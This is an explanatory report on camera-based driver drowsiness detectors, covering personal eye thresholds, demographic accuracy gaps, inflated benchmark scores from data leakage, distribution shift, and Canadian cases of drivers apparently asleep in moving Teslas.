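This only works if the software measures the open-eye value when the driver is alert. Suppose A gets into the car after a night shift with drooping lids, and the software records 0.22 as normal. It will then count A's eyes as closed only below 0.165. Over the next minute, A's lids droop to 0.17 for twelve seconds and shut completely for three. With the correct baseline, the software would count fifteen seconds of closure, or 25 per cent of the minute. With the drowsy baseline, it counts three seconds, or 5 per cent. It would still detect A falling asleep, but it would miss much of the drooping beforehand.

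A car could also misread a driver whose eyes are narrower than its owner's if it stores the owner's normal eye opening as a baseline and doesn't detect a change of driver. Li was driving his sister's car, and the man in the Lexus story had a loan car. This explanation is only a guess, since nobody has shown that either car calibrates to its driver at all.

Updating the baseline during the drive would deal with a new driver, but it brings back the first problem, because the software could come to treat lids that sink slowly over two hours as normal. *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems* (2026) describes a warning system that learns and adapts a personal eye threshold and also takes account of speed and time spent driving. Such evidence from outside the face gives the software some chance of detecting that a driver has been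 drowsy all along.

Narrow-eyed drivers have less room for measurement error, even with a perfect personal baseline. If each eye is 30 pixels wide in the image, A's open eye is 9.6 pixels high and B's is 6. Their personal cut-offs are 7.2 and 4.5 pixels. If glare makes the software place the lids two pixels too close together, A's eye measures 7.6 pixels and still counts as open, but B's measures 4 and counts as closed. A sharper camera would help B more than adjusting the cut-off further.

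### A test of personal thresholds

Brown and colleagues' simulator work showed that a detector can improve greatly when it adjusts for each driver's normal behaviour. Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) tried this with eyes and mouths in *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*. Each participant sat for five seconds with eyes open and mouth closed while the software averaged their eye aspect ratio (EAR) and mouth aspect ratio (MAR). It then counted the eyes as closed when the EAR was below 75 per cent of that participant's average, and the mouth as yawning when the MAR was above 140 per cent of theirs.

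The researchers used public collections of 84,898 eye images and 5,119 mouth images, and added about 1,000 images of their own from a simulator and real driving. They held back 15 per cent of each set for testing. They also trained two neural networks, one for eyes and one for mouths, to classify images directly from the pixels without personal calibration. The table shows the percentage of images that each method classified correctly.

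| Task | Same threshold for everyone | Personal threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes open or closed | 91.70 | 93.23 | 99.10 |
| Yawning or not | 95.90 | 97.23 | 98.80 |

The abstract gives the benefit of personal thresholds as 2 to 3 per cent, but these figures show gains of about 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. The gain for open eyes alone was much larger. The software recognised 89.0 per cent of open eyes with a common threshold and 98.9 per cent with personal thresholds. The share of open eyes it misread as closed fell from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent, which is what DerekTLM was asking for.

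If recognition of open eyes improved by ten points and the total by only 1.5, recognition of closed eyes must have got worse. The common threshold recognised 95.0 per cent of closed eyes. If both methods were tested on the same images, the published figures imply that the personal thresholds recognised only about 86 per cent. Part of the improvement would then have come from a more lenient cut-off, which reduces false alarms but misses more closed eyes. The 86 per cent is a rough estimate because the paper's numbers are not fully consistent. Its overall score for yawns with personal thresholds, 97.23 per cent, is slightly lower than both of its separate scores for yawning and non-yawning mouths, which is impossible if all three describe the same images.

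The test of personal thresholds may also have been very small. A personal threshold needs a calibration session, and the paper describes one only for the team's own participants. If the comparison used only their roughly 1,000 images, the test portion was about 150, and a gain of 1.5 points amounts to two or three images. Ersoy and colleagues report no separate results for people with narrow eyes. They measured how well the software distinguished open eyes from closed ones, not whether it detected drowsiness, and they did not try calibrating anyone who was already sleepy.

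The neural networks beat both kinds of threshold without being calibrated to the individual driver. Calibration may still be useful, because a network learns what open eyes look like from its training images and may do badly on faces that were rare among them.

### An audit of six drowsiness detectors

A team at the company Catalink tested six drowsiness detectors for this kind of unevenness and presented the results at CBMI 2026, a multimedia conference in Toulouse. ALFIE, a European research project on ethical AI that includes Catalink, describes the work in *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* Five of the detectors were models that anyone can download, and the sixth was Catalink's own. The team ran each one on the full camera image and again on an image cropped to the face, for a total of 12 configurations.

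The test set held about 2,000 images from three public driving collections, half of alert drivers and half of drowsy ones. Five people labelled every image for glasses, facial hair, and the driver's perceived gender and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian, Middle Eastern and other. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The drivers might describe their own gender or ethnicity differently.

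The team compared the groups mainly by F1, a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's "drowsy" results that are correct, and recall, the share of drowsy drivers it detects. It is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table uses invented groups, each with 100 drowsy and 100 alert images, to show how large the audit's gaps are.

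| Illustrative group | Drowsy images caught | Alert images wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best served | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 27 points lower | 50 | 40 | 53 |
| 42 points lower | 30 | 28 | 38 |

In the audit, the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups ranged from 27 to 42 points across all configurations. In the last row of the illustration, the detector flags drowsy and alert people almost equally often, so a warning is almost no help in judging whether someone is drowsy.

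The models tended to do worst on drivers whom the annotators had labelled African or Middle Eastern. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in the test, so a few unusually difficult images can't explain its low scores. The other three characteristics produced smaller gaps. The next table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Characteristic | Configurations with a significant gap, out of 12 | Most common direction |
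|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 12 | African and Middle Eastern drivers often worst served |
| Gender | 8 | Men detected better in 7 |
| Glasses | 10 | Wearers detected worse in 9 |
| Facial hair | 11 | Bearded drivers detected better in 9 |

The result for glasses makes sense because glasses cover or distort the eyes. The advantage for bearded men is odd, since a beard doesn't make a tired face easier to read. The team suspects shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in its training images.

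F1 can mislead in comparisons like these because it depends on what share of each group is drowsy. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of drowsy drivers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of alert ones in every group. Its F1 would be 80 in a group of 100 drowsy and 100 alert drivers, but only 44 in a group of 20 drowsy and 180 alert drivers. The audit's images were evenly split between drowsy and alert overall, but may not have been within each ethnic group, so some of the 27 to 42 points could come from the mix of images.

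Miss rates don't have this problem, because they count only drowsy drivers. One model missed 31 per cent of drowsy women and 15 per cent of drowsy men. A buyer who saw only its overall accuracy could not have known about this difference.

An average fairness score can mislead in the opposite way. When the team ranked the models by this score, the two "fairest" were close to guessing at random. A detector that performs equally badly for everyone has no gaps, so a fairness score means little unless the detector also works.

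### What Catalink tried, and what the audit left out

Catalink's own model, Custom Drowsy, was also its attempt at a remedy. The team changed what the model learns rather than designing an elaborate new architecture. But Custom Drowsy was one of the six models in the audit, and all six had an ethnic gap of at least 27 points in every configuration.

Cropping the image to the face removes the seats and windows, which can help a model overall without making it equally good on every face. In an earlier comparison, *Driver Drowsiness Detection on the Edge* (Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis, 2026) found that cropping and adjusting the contrast raised one model's accuracy on a set of yawning images from 65 to 96 per cent, and another's from 52 to 86 per cent. But the ethnic gaps remained when the audit tested cropped images.

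Nobody has shown that any of the six models runs in a production car. Carmakers and their suppliers use their own software and usually an infrared camera, so we can't tell from the audit whether the system in an XPeng or a Lexus works equally well for all drivers. But the audit does show that someone who downloads a detector and puts it in a car or a phone app could end up with one that works much worse for some groups.

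The audit also used still images, so it left out the timing that working systems use to filter out blinks and other momentary errors. Timing would not remove an error present in every frame, like driver B's. The gaps between groups might therefore shrink or grow in a system that uses timing, depending on whether the errors are brief or constant.

It is also unclear how many different people the 2,000 images show. Public driving collections often contain many frames of a few dozen drivers. If most of the bearded faces belonged to a few men who acted out drowsiness very clearly, beards would seem to help. A significance test that treated each frame as a separate person would make such a result look more certain than it is.

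### Earlier audits found different gaps

An older audit, which used video, found the opposite result on gender. In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) tested a model that tracks how often, how far and how fast people blink. Sixty volunteers had filmed themselves for about ten minutes in each of three states, which they labelled alert, low vigilant and drowsy. When no one appeared in both the training and test data, the model classified 70.4 per cent of the women's videos correctly, but only 57.5 per cent of the men's.

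They suspected that beards were part of the reason. Men often touched their faces, which made the software miss blinks or count false ones, and some had facial hair, shaded eyes or dark skin that may have interfered with the measurements. In the CBMI audit, however, detection usually worked better for bearded drivers and for men. The two teams used different models and different people, and only nine of the 60 volunteers were women. The conflicting results make it unlikely that beards or gender have one fixed effect on how visible drowsiness is, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the data.

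The audits agree more closely about ethnicity. In the 2021 test, the model was right on 66.7 per cent of videos of Caucasian volunteers and 50.0 per cent of videos of Middle Eastern volunteers. When volunteers had described themselves as only low vigilant, it still classified them as drowsy in seven of eight videos (88 per cent) for the Middle Eastern group and two of ten (20 per cent) for the Caucasian group. Grzelak and Brandao add that groups may differ in how they rate their own sleepiness. If so, some of the apparent errors would be in the labels.

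Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2020), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, trained neural networks on three widely used public datasets. The networks scored well on images held back for testing, but their accuracy dropped substantially on a new set chosen to represent South African drivers. Some of that drop may come from differences in cameras or lighting. To find which people a model fails on without sorting them by race, the researchers arranged the test faces in a grid with similar faces together, then coloured it by accuracy, so that a patch of errors shows which faces the training data lacks.

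A grid like that might have picked out drivers such as Chang Yan, whose problem is hard to see in results grouped by ethnicity. East Asian volunteers in the 2021 audit did as well as Caucasian ones, at 66.7 per cent, although their score fell to 47.6 per cent when the researchers removed all East Asian faces from the training data. In the CBMI audit, East Asian people were not among the groups that most often got the worst results. Neither result refutes the complaints from China, because neither team sorted drivers by how far their eyes open. Measuring each alert driver's eye aspect ratio and reporting false alarms separately for the narrowest eyes would test those complaints directly.

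## Why a detector that scores 99 per cent on its benchmark can fail on new drivers

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that researchers use to compare detectors. A high score on one doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere, as Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke found with South African drivers. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (Zaman, Chatterjee and Sharma, 2025) reports 99.6 per cent accuracy on NTHU-DDD, a widely used collection of driver videos. It does not state whether the same people appear in both the training and test images, so the score may not show how well the detector works on new drivers.

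### Thirty-six people told to look drowsy

National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan made the NTHU-DDD dataset from about nine and a half hours of infrared video of 36 people. *Drivers' Comprehensive Emotion Recognition Based on HAM* describes the procedure. Each person sat in a chair and played a simple driving game with a wheel and pedals, while an experimenter told them which expressions to make. They yawned, nodded and blinked slowly to show drowsiness, and talked, laughed and looked to the sides to show alertness. Most recordings lasted 60 or 90 seconds, and the conditions included glasses, sunglasses and night lighting.

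Acted drowsiness is safe and cheap to record, and the researchers know which state each person was meant to show. But the people in the videos may not have been sleepy, and *UL-DD* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, warns that pretended drowsiness may not be useful for detecting real drowsiness.

Zaman and colleagues used 66,521 still images from the collection, 36,030 of them labelled drowsy. They shrank each image to 96 by 96 pixels and passed it to a small neural network. Two layers scan the image for local patterns such as edges and curves, a third combines the results, and the last gives a probability for each state. The third layer alone has about four million adjustable weights, more than enough to memorise details of particular images.

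The network made 48 errors on 13,312 test images, or one in 277. Apparently 27 were missed drowsy images and 21 were false alarms, although the paper calls the 27 "true negatives", which would be correct answers. Zaman and colleagues compare this result with earlier scores of 85 to 96 per cent on the same dataset, but the comparison means little if the other teams divided the images differently.

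### Who was in the test set

The test set holds 20.0 per cent of the drowsy images and 20.0 per cent of the alert ones, which suggests that software shuffled all the images and held back a fifth. Holding back every image of certain people would rarely give such even shares, because people contribute different numbers of images.

Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) downloaded a set of NTHU-DDD images for *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* and found that it contained only four drivers. They had 36,023 drowsy images, seven fewer than Zaman and colleagues, and 29,906 alert images, 585 fewer. The two teams probably started from the same download. If so, the 99.6 per cent score comes from images of four people, not 36.

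If so, the same people must appear in both training and test images, because the four drivers supply about 10, 28, 29 and 33 per cent of the images and no combination of whole drivers adds up to 20 per cent. This is an inference from the counts, and Zaman and colleagues could settle it by publishing their list of test images.

### Leakage between neighbouring frames

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data, which makes the test too easy. The YawDD+ test leaked through its shuffled frames, and a random split of NTHU-DDD would leak in the same way. In Ajayi and colleagues' download, 99.9 per cent of adjacent images were consecutive frames, a thirtieth of a second apart. A random split puts about 24 of the 30 frames from each second of video in training and the other six in the test. The network can then label a test frame correctly by matching it to a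 training frame from the same moment, without learning anything about drowsiness.

*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between classes among the symptoms of leakage. Zaman and colleagues' results have both, although exaggerated acting could also make the classes easy to separate.

Other drowsiness researchers report splitting frames at random. Herath, Abeyrathne and Jayaweera (2025), in *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring*, took 3,418 frames from 54 videos of 18 people, shuffled them and kept a tenth for testing. Their best model scored 0.986 out of 1 on a standard measure of object detection. A review, *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), found that studies of detectors meant to work across people often put parts of each person's data in both the training and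 test sets.

The car industry has the same problem. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer recalled pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 for validation. Four other engineers gave similar accounts, while interviewees in design and verification roles had never come across leakage.

Even a little leakage can inflate a score. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports an experiment that began with a clean split of road images and added leakage in steps of ten per cent. Each of the first two steps raised the scores by more than 12 per cent, and no later step raised them by more than 5 per cent.

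### The same data, split two ways

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to test the same methods on the same recordings with both kinds of split. *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* did this with heartbeat data. Thirty people wore a wristband and, for comparison, medical electrodes during a 45-minute ride in a simulator with partial automation. Observers rated their drowsiness from video. For the 27 people with usable wristband data, the researchers compared a random split with training on 26 people and testing on the one left out, repeated for each person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

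| Sensor and method | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband, nearest neighbour | 92.13 | 55.44 |
| Wristband, random forest | 91.58 | 62.36 |
| Wristband, single cut-off | 77.60 | 73.39 |
| Electrodes, random forest | 97.37 | 70.64 |
| Electrodes, single cut-off | 81.36 | 78.94 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar training example and copies its label. Each example summarised five minutes of heartbeats, and a new one began every two seconds, so neighbouring examples shared 298 of their 300 seconds. Under the random split, the most similar example usually came from the same person, two seconds earlier or later. When the training data excluded the person being tested, the method's score fell by 37 percentage points. Its F1 score for drowsy examples fell from 0.83 to 0.12, so it had almost stopped detecting drowsiness.

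The single cut-off, which compares one measurement with one number, hardly lost accuracy on new drivers because it cannot memorise individuals. But it wasn't a good detector. About 79 per cent of the wristband examples were not drowsy, so a program that always output "not drowsy" would have been right about as often.

This experiment used heart signals and long overlapping windows, so a camera system might not lose as much accuracy. In another study, which Ajayi and colleagues cite, a system that combined brain waves with eye tracking was 99.93 per cent accurate within a recording session, 88.67 per cent across sessions and 78.19 per cent across people. About half of the loss appeared when the system was tested on the same people in a different session.

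Ajayi and colleagues trained models on three of the drivers in their own NTHU-DDD images and tested them on the fourth. Their chosen model was right 55.6 per cent of the time, against 53.0 per cent for a program that always answered "drowsy". The model wrongly flagged 55 per cent of the alert examples as drowsy. The split by driver does not explain the whole fall from 99.6 to 55.6 per cent, because the model received only measurements of how far the eyes were open and could not use the yawns and nods that the actors performed.

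Xie and Xiao (2026), in *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection*, made a fairer comparison by dividing NTHU-DDD by person. A network that worked from single images, as Zaman and colleagues' did, scored 83.2 per cent. Their full system, which also analyses changes over time, scored 91.8 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the precision and recall that Xie and Xiao report for the full system do not produce the F1 score they give. Still, for a single-image detector on unfamiliar actors, 83 per cent (an error in every six images) is a more believable estimate than 99.6 per cent (an error in every 277).

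Splitting the data by person also lowers scores on UTA-RLDD, the collection of self-filmed videos that Herath and colleagues used. *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) tested a blink-based detector on people it had not trained on. The detector correctly classified 52.5 per cent of videos as alert, low vigilant or drowsy, and 80.4 per cent when the videos were only alert or drowsy.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

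Splitting a dataset by person still leaves the same cameras, rooms and instructions in both the training and test sets. Xie and Xiao also trained their system on one dataset and tested it on another. The accuracy of the version trained on NTHU-DDD fell from 91.8 per cent to 78.8 per cent when tested on YawDD, the collection of acted yawns. Its error rate rose from about 8 to 21 per cent. Across all 12 pairings of training and test datasets, drawn from four datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

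Some of that loss comes from differences in how the datasets are labelled. Xie and Xiao counted every yawning segment in YawDD as fatigue, while drowsiness in NTHU-DDD also includes nodding and slow blinking. They also describe UTA-RLDD as footage of driving on public roads, which it is not. Their experiment therefore compares collections of mostly staged or stationary video, and is weak evidence of how far accuracy would fall in traffic.

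*In-the-wild Drowsiness Detection from Facial Expressions* gives some idea of how much harder it is to detect drowsiness in real drivers. It used video from cameras in the vehicles of night-shift workers in Boston, Chicago and Cairo. The best model scored 0.78 on ten people it had not been trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Four ways the road can differ from the training data

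Let x be what the camera records and y the driver's true state, drowsy or alert. P(x) is how common each kind of image is, P(y) is how common each state is, and P(y|x) is how likely a state is, given an image. A detector learns to estimate P(y|x) from its training data. Distribution shift means that at least one of these three distributions differs between training and use.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes when night falls, when a driver puts on sunglasses or when a carmaker moves the camera. Researchers call this covariate shift if P(y|x), the relationship between inputs and labels, stays the same. An eyelid that covers the pupil still means the same thing, but the software may no longer find the eyelid. Researchers often remove such cases before testing. The night-shift team discarded videos from cameras mounted away from the steering column, partly because its face-tracking software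 worked poorly on them, and kept 1,450 of 2,034 videos. *Lightweight and Real-Time Driver Fatigue Detection Based on MG-YOLOv8* reports 94.5 per cent accuracy on YawDD videos after leaving out every driver in sunglasses.

Real drivers are seldom drowsy, so the base rate, P(y), is lower on the road than in the benchmark. Drowsiness appears in 54 per cent of Zaman and colleagues' images. In the night-shift videos, annotators found 61 minutes of extreme drowsiness, less than one per cent of the footage, even though the researchers had kept only drives after which people rated their sleepiness at 6 or higher. When drowsiness is rare, most warnings can be false even if the detector recognises drowsy and alert drivers as reliably as it did in testing.

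The probability that a driver is drowsy given a particular sign, P(y|x), can also change. In NTHU-DDD a yawn nearly always means "drowsy", because the script put yawns in the drowsy scenes. But if half the minutes in a set of early-morning drives are drowsy, and both alert and drowsy drivers yawn in 10 minutes out of 100, the probability of drowsiness given a yawn is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50 per cent. That equals the share of drowsy minutes overall, so the yawn is no evidence of drowsiness. The meaning of the body's other signals may change in a similar way. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) found that these signals differed significantly depending on what had made people drowsy, so a model trained on one cause may miss another.

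A change in the base rate also alters P(y|x), because P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) ÷ P(x). To tell whether the base rate changed or the drivers' appearance within each group did, researchers have to check P(x|y), which describes how people look when alert and how they look when drowsy. In the morning example, P(x|y) differed for the alert group because alert drivers yawned more than the alert actors did.

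Finally, a detector's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of drivers changes, even if its accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose a detector is right for 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B. On a benchmark with nine drivers from group A for every one from group B, it scores 92.5 per cent. Among buyers split equally between the groups, it scores 82.5 per cent. The CBMI audit found gaps between ethnic groups large enough for this to matter.

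A random split of one dataset does not test how a detector handles a change in lighting, base rate, script or people, because the training and test images share all four.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in its training data. The CBMI team suspected this in its odd result for beards. *Federated Learning for Drowsiness Detection in Connected Vehicles* (2024) gives an example from YawDD. If the training videos show only yawning and normal driving, an open mouth is enough to identify a yawn. The rule stops working once the researchers add videos of people talking.

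A detector would score far higher on NTHU-DDD by recognising the recording than by recognising the driver. The drivers acted drowsy and alert in separate scripted scenes, so a shirt collar, the position of the head or the light on a wall could identify the scene and therefore the label. Recognising the driver would not be enough to explain a score of 99.6 per cent. By Ajayi and colleagues' counts, always guessing each driver's more common state would be right only 56 per cent of the time.

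Nobody has reported which features Zaman and colleagues' network relies on. One check would be to cover the face in every image and retrain the network. If it still scored well above 56 per cent on a random split, it would be using the surroundings to classify the images.

### Why a detector can be confident and wrong

Many networks, including the one by Zaman and colleagues, turn a score z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 3 gives 95 per cent. Suppose a yawn detector has learned z = 10 × (mouth aspect ratio) − 5 from videos of yawning and normal driving.

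| Driver | Mouth aspect ratio | Score z | Reported probability of a yawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving normally | 0.1 | −4 | 2 per cent |
| Yawning | 0.8 | 3 | 95 per cent |
| Singing loudly | 0.9 | 4 | 98 per cent |

The detector's most confident prediction is for the singer, although its training data includes no examples of singing. Its probability depends on how far the mouth's features are from the boundary between the two classes, not on how closely the driver resembles anyone in the training data. The detector could output "neither" only if engineers added a separate check for unfamiliar input.

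Xie and Xiao tried to get a more reliable measure of confidence by running their network ten times on the same video, each time with a random part switched off. If the answers varied widely, the system lowered its confidence and analysed more video before deciding. They grouped the predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 7.8 percentage points on familiar datasets and 12.4 on unfamiliar ones. Waiting longer reduced false alarms by 35 per cent on familiar datasets and 25 per cent on unfamiliar ones. All ten runs can make the same mistake because they come from one network trained on one set of videos.

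### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data reduces errors that come from having too few examples, but it doesn't make the training data more like real driving. Another thousand scripted recordings in which only drowsy people yawn would strengthen the detector's rule that a yawn means drowsiness.

Many frames from a few drivers also provide less information than the frame count suggests. Ajayi and colleagues had 65,929 frames but only four drivers. Their model caught between 56 and 94 per cent of drowsy examples, depending on the driver, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The uncertainty in the average is roughly 17 ÷ √4, or about 9 points, however many frames each driver supplies. With 36 equally varied drivers, it would be 17 ÷ √36, or about 3 points.

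More varied data should help, but when Xie and Xiao trained on a mixture of all four datasets, the average loss fell only from 12.8 to 10.5 points. The small gain is puzzling, because the mixture presumably included examples from the dataset being tested. Data on real drowsiness also takes a lot of work to collect. The night-shift study recruited 223 people and recorded them for up to two weeks each to obtain its 61 minutes of extreme drowsiness.

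### Failures that need no shift

Poor labels can cause errors on new drivers even without distribution shift. Whole-video labels mislabelled many YawDD frames, and they are also unreliable for drowsiness. *Detecting Driver Fatigue With Eye Blink Behavior* (2024) points out that even a drowsy person has alert moments. In the wristband study, two trained observers initially agreed on only 78 per cent of the one-minute clips they rated.

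NTHU-DDD's labels have a different fault. According to *Long-term Multi-granularity Deep Framework for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2018), they can depend on the previous several seconds, so a driver who has just recovered may still be labelled drowsy. This makes 99.6 per cent even harder to believe. At 30 frames a second, Zaman and colleagues' images amount to about 37 minutes of video, and their error rate corresponds to eight seconds of it. A network that receives one image at a time has no information about what the driver was doing three seconds earlier. If the images have these delayed labels, a few slow recoveries would account for all eight seconds of error unless the network had memorised neighbouring frames and their labels, so leakage can hide bad labels as well as inflate the score.

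Sometimes drivers who show the same visible signs are in different states. If seven in ten drivers with a certain droop of the eyelids are drowsy, even the best possible detector will be wrong about three in ten of them, however much data it has. This probably explains part of why the night-shift model scored only 0.78, even though it was trained and tested on similar drivers, cameras and labels. Disagreement between annotators and differences between individual drivers may explain the rest, but the study cannot separate these causes.

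A badly chosen threshold is the easiest fault to fix. Herath and colleagues note that typical cut-offs for the eye aspect ratio range from 0.15 to 0.25 and often need adjusting by hand for different drivers or lighting. Ajayi and colleagues tried five cut-offs from 0.19 to 0.23, and their model's accuracy stayed between 55.6 and 55.7 per cent. A threshold could still be the cause, because the cut-off affected only one of the model's four eye measurements, and the model's final threshold for calling a driver drowsy could be wrong.

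The results for individual drivers suggest that the warning threshold was wrong for one of them, driver 006. The model caught 94 per cent of this driver's drowsy examples, but more than half of its warnings were false. It scored 0.78 across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is chance, so a higher threshold would have removed many false alarms but missed some drowsy examples. For driver 002 it scored 0.54, and no threshold would have made it useful.

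## Sleeping drivers whom the camera missed

A missed detection is harder to notice than a false alarm because the car makes no sound, so people usually learn of it only after a crash or when someone outside the car sees the driver. In 2026 Canadian police and passing motorists reported several people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, and news outlets often assumed that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, was in control.

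### What police and witnesses saw

On 5 July a motorist, Caleigh King, filmed a woman in a Tesla Model Y on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia. Carscoops' *A Tesla Driver Appears To Nap At 62 MPH With Two Kids* describes the woman's head as slumped and the car as travelling at about 100 km/h. King said two children were in the back. CTV News' *Video of Tesla driver seemingly asleep on B.C. highway prompts RCMP investigation* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began an investigation. A police spokesman said the outcome could range from a ticket to criminal charges.

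The woman was wearing sunglasses, so the main evidence that she was asleep is her posture. Carscoops infers that the car "presumably" had FSD and that the glasses seem to have fooled its monitoring.

The evidence is better when a police officer saw the driver. At 7:45 a.m. on 27 August, an officer on his way to an urgent call passed a Tesla in Langley, near Vancouver, whose driver had his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel. The officer abandoned the call to stop him. The driver denied having slept, but the RCMP (2026) said that the officer's observations and body-worn camera appeared to show him asleep. Ali (2026) reports in *Another Tesla driver caught sleeping at the wheel in Langley* that he was fined C$368 for driving without due care.

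No officer was present in North Vancouver on 11 August. *B.C. woman fined for sleeping as Tesla drove on major highway* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes how police used a witness's video to trace the car's owner and matched her appearance to that of the driver, whose eyes were closed. She received the same fine for the same offence.

In November, police in Ontario charged a Tesla driver with careless driving after the driver allegedly fell asleep in rush-hour traffic on Highway 417, according to Global News' *Tesla driver found asleep on Highway 417 during Ottawa rush hour* (2026). Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, adds that the officer reported closed eyes and hands off the wheel, and gives the penalty as C$490. CTV called the car "self-driving" in Dyson's *Ottawa driver charged for sleeping behind the wheel of self-driving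 car* (2026), although a Level 2 system requires an awake driver.

These accounts describe closed eyes and idle hands, which are good evidence of sleep but don't show what the car was doing. If the drivers slept for more than a few seconds, something else must have been steering, possibly FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for keeping a car in its lane. Fadilpasic writes that Canadian police spent the year catching people asleep with FSD enabled, which is more than the police accounts show.

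The monitoring also may not have failed in every case. A ten-second video of a sleeping driver could end just before an alarm sounds. The car's records could show how long the driver's eyes had been closed, what the camera had registered and whether the car had already sounded a warning.

Drivers' own accounts don't help much. In March an officer in Coquitlam saw a woman in an electric car with her eyes closed and her arms crossed, in rain and rush-hour traffic. She said she had "zoned out" but was fully alert with her hands on the wheel. Daily Hive's *B.C. EV driver caught asleep during rush hour traffic* (2026) reports that police video did not support her account. She may have been lying, but people who nod off briefly don't always know it.

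### The 43 videos and the letter to Washington

On 9 September Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, whose department includes NHTSA. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026.

The 43 videos show that the problem isn't confined to one or two drivers, but not how often Tesla drivers fall asleep. Nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, or how many hours of driving the videos should be compared with. Some of the people filmed may also have been pretending. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes drivers who film themselves breaking the law with FSD to get attention online.

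Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's cabin camera with its view blocked or with the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat, and what findings would make the agency treat the monitoring as a safety defect. His office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), gives 30 September as the deadline for a reply. In the letter, he also objected to Tesla's message suggesting FSD to drowsy drivers, which he distinguished from offering help to an alert driver who briefly drifts out of lane.

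Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla has previously said that Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. That statement doesn't address whether the car can detect when a driver fails to meet this requirement.

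NHTSA concluded in an earlier analysis that Tesla's Autopilot took over much of the driving without doing enough to keep the driver engaged. Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in 2023 to improve the checks on drivers' attention.

The agency is currently investigating 3.2 million Teslas with FSD for a different fault. The cars may fail to detect when their view of the road is poor, or fail to warn the driver in time to respond. NHTSA has linked nine incidents to this problem, including one death. Even a timely warning about fog or glare won't help a driver who sleeps through it. But the investigation could end in a recall without anyone finding out how well the cabin camera detects sleep.

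### How a sleeper can look like an attentive driver

Dark glasses can hide a driver's eyes, which provide the most useful evidence of sleep. Some tinted lenses let infrared light through, so an infrared camera can record the eyes almost normally. Others absorb or reflect it, and the camera records two dark patches or a bright reflection. The software may still find the nose, mouth and outline of the face, but it can't measure how far the eyelids are open.

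PERCLOS then depends on how the software treats the missing frames. Suppose a camera records 1,800 frames in a minute, but reflections hide the eyes in 1,620 of them. The eyes are closed in 90 of the other 180. The table shows three ways of calculating PERCLOS from this minute, for a system that warns at 15 per cent.

| Treatment of the 1,620 frames without visible eyes | PERCLOS | Result |
|---|---|---|
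| Count the eyes as open | 90 ÷ 1,800 = 5 per cent | No warning |
| Leave the frames out | 90 ÷ 180 = 50 per cent | Warning, based on six seconds of video |
| Count the eyes as closed | 1,710 ÷ 1,800 = 95 per cent | Warning |

Counting hidden eyes as closed would flag this driver, but an alert driver in the same glasses would score at least 90 per cent. Excluding frames where the eyes are hidden is more sensible, but it leaves only six seconds of data, or none if the lenses hide the eyes all the time.

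The software must then use other signals. The obvious choice is head direction, which the camera can usually estimate without seeing the eyes. This works well when a driver turns towards a passenger or the driver's chin drops to the chest, but it fails when a headrest supports the sleeper's head and the face still points at the road. Stillness alone doesn't show that a driver is asleep, because an attentive driver on a straight, empty motorway may sit just as still.

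Head position doesn't fully explain the July case, if the woman really was asleep. Her head had slumped, which the camera might have detected even if it couldn't see her eyes. Perhaps her head hadn't moved far enough to cross the system's threshold, or the car had already warned her. Without the car's data, it's only a guess that her sunglasses were to blame.

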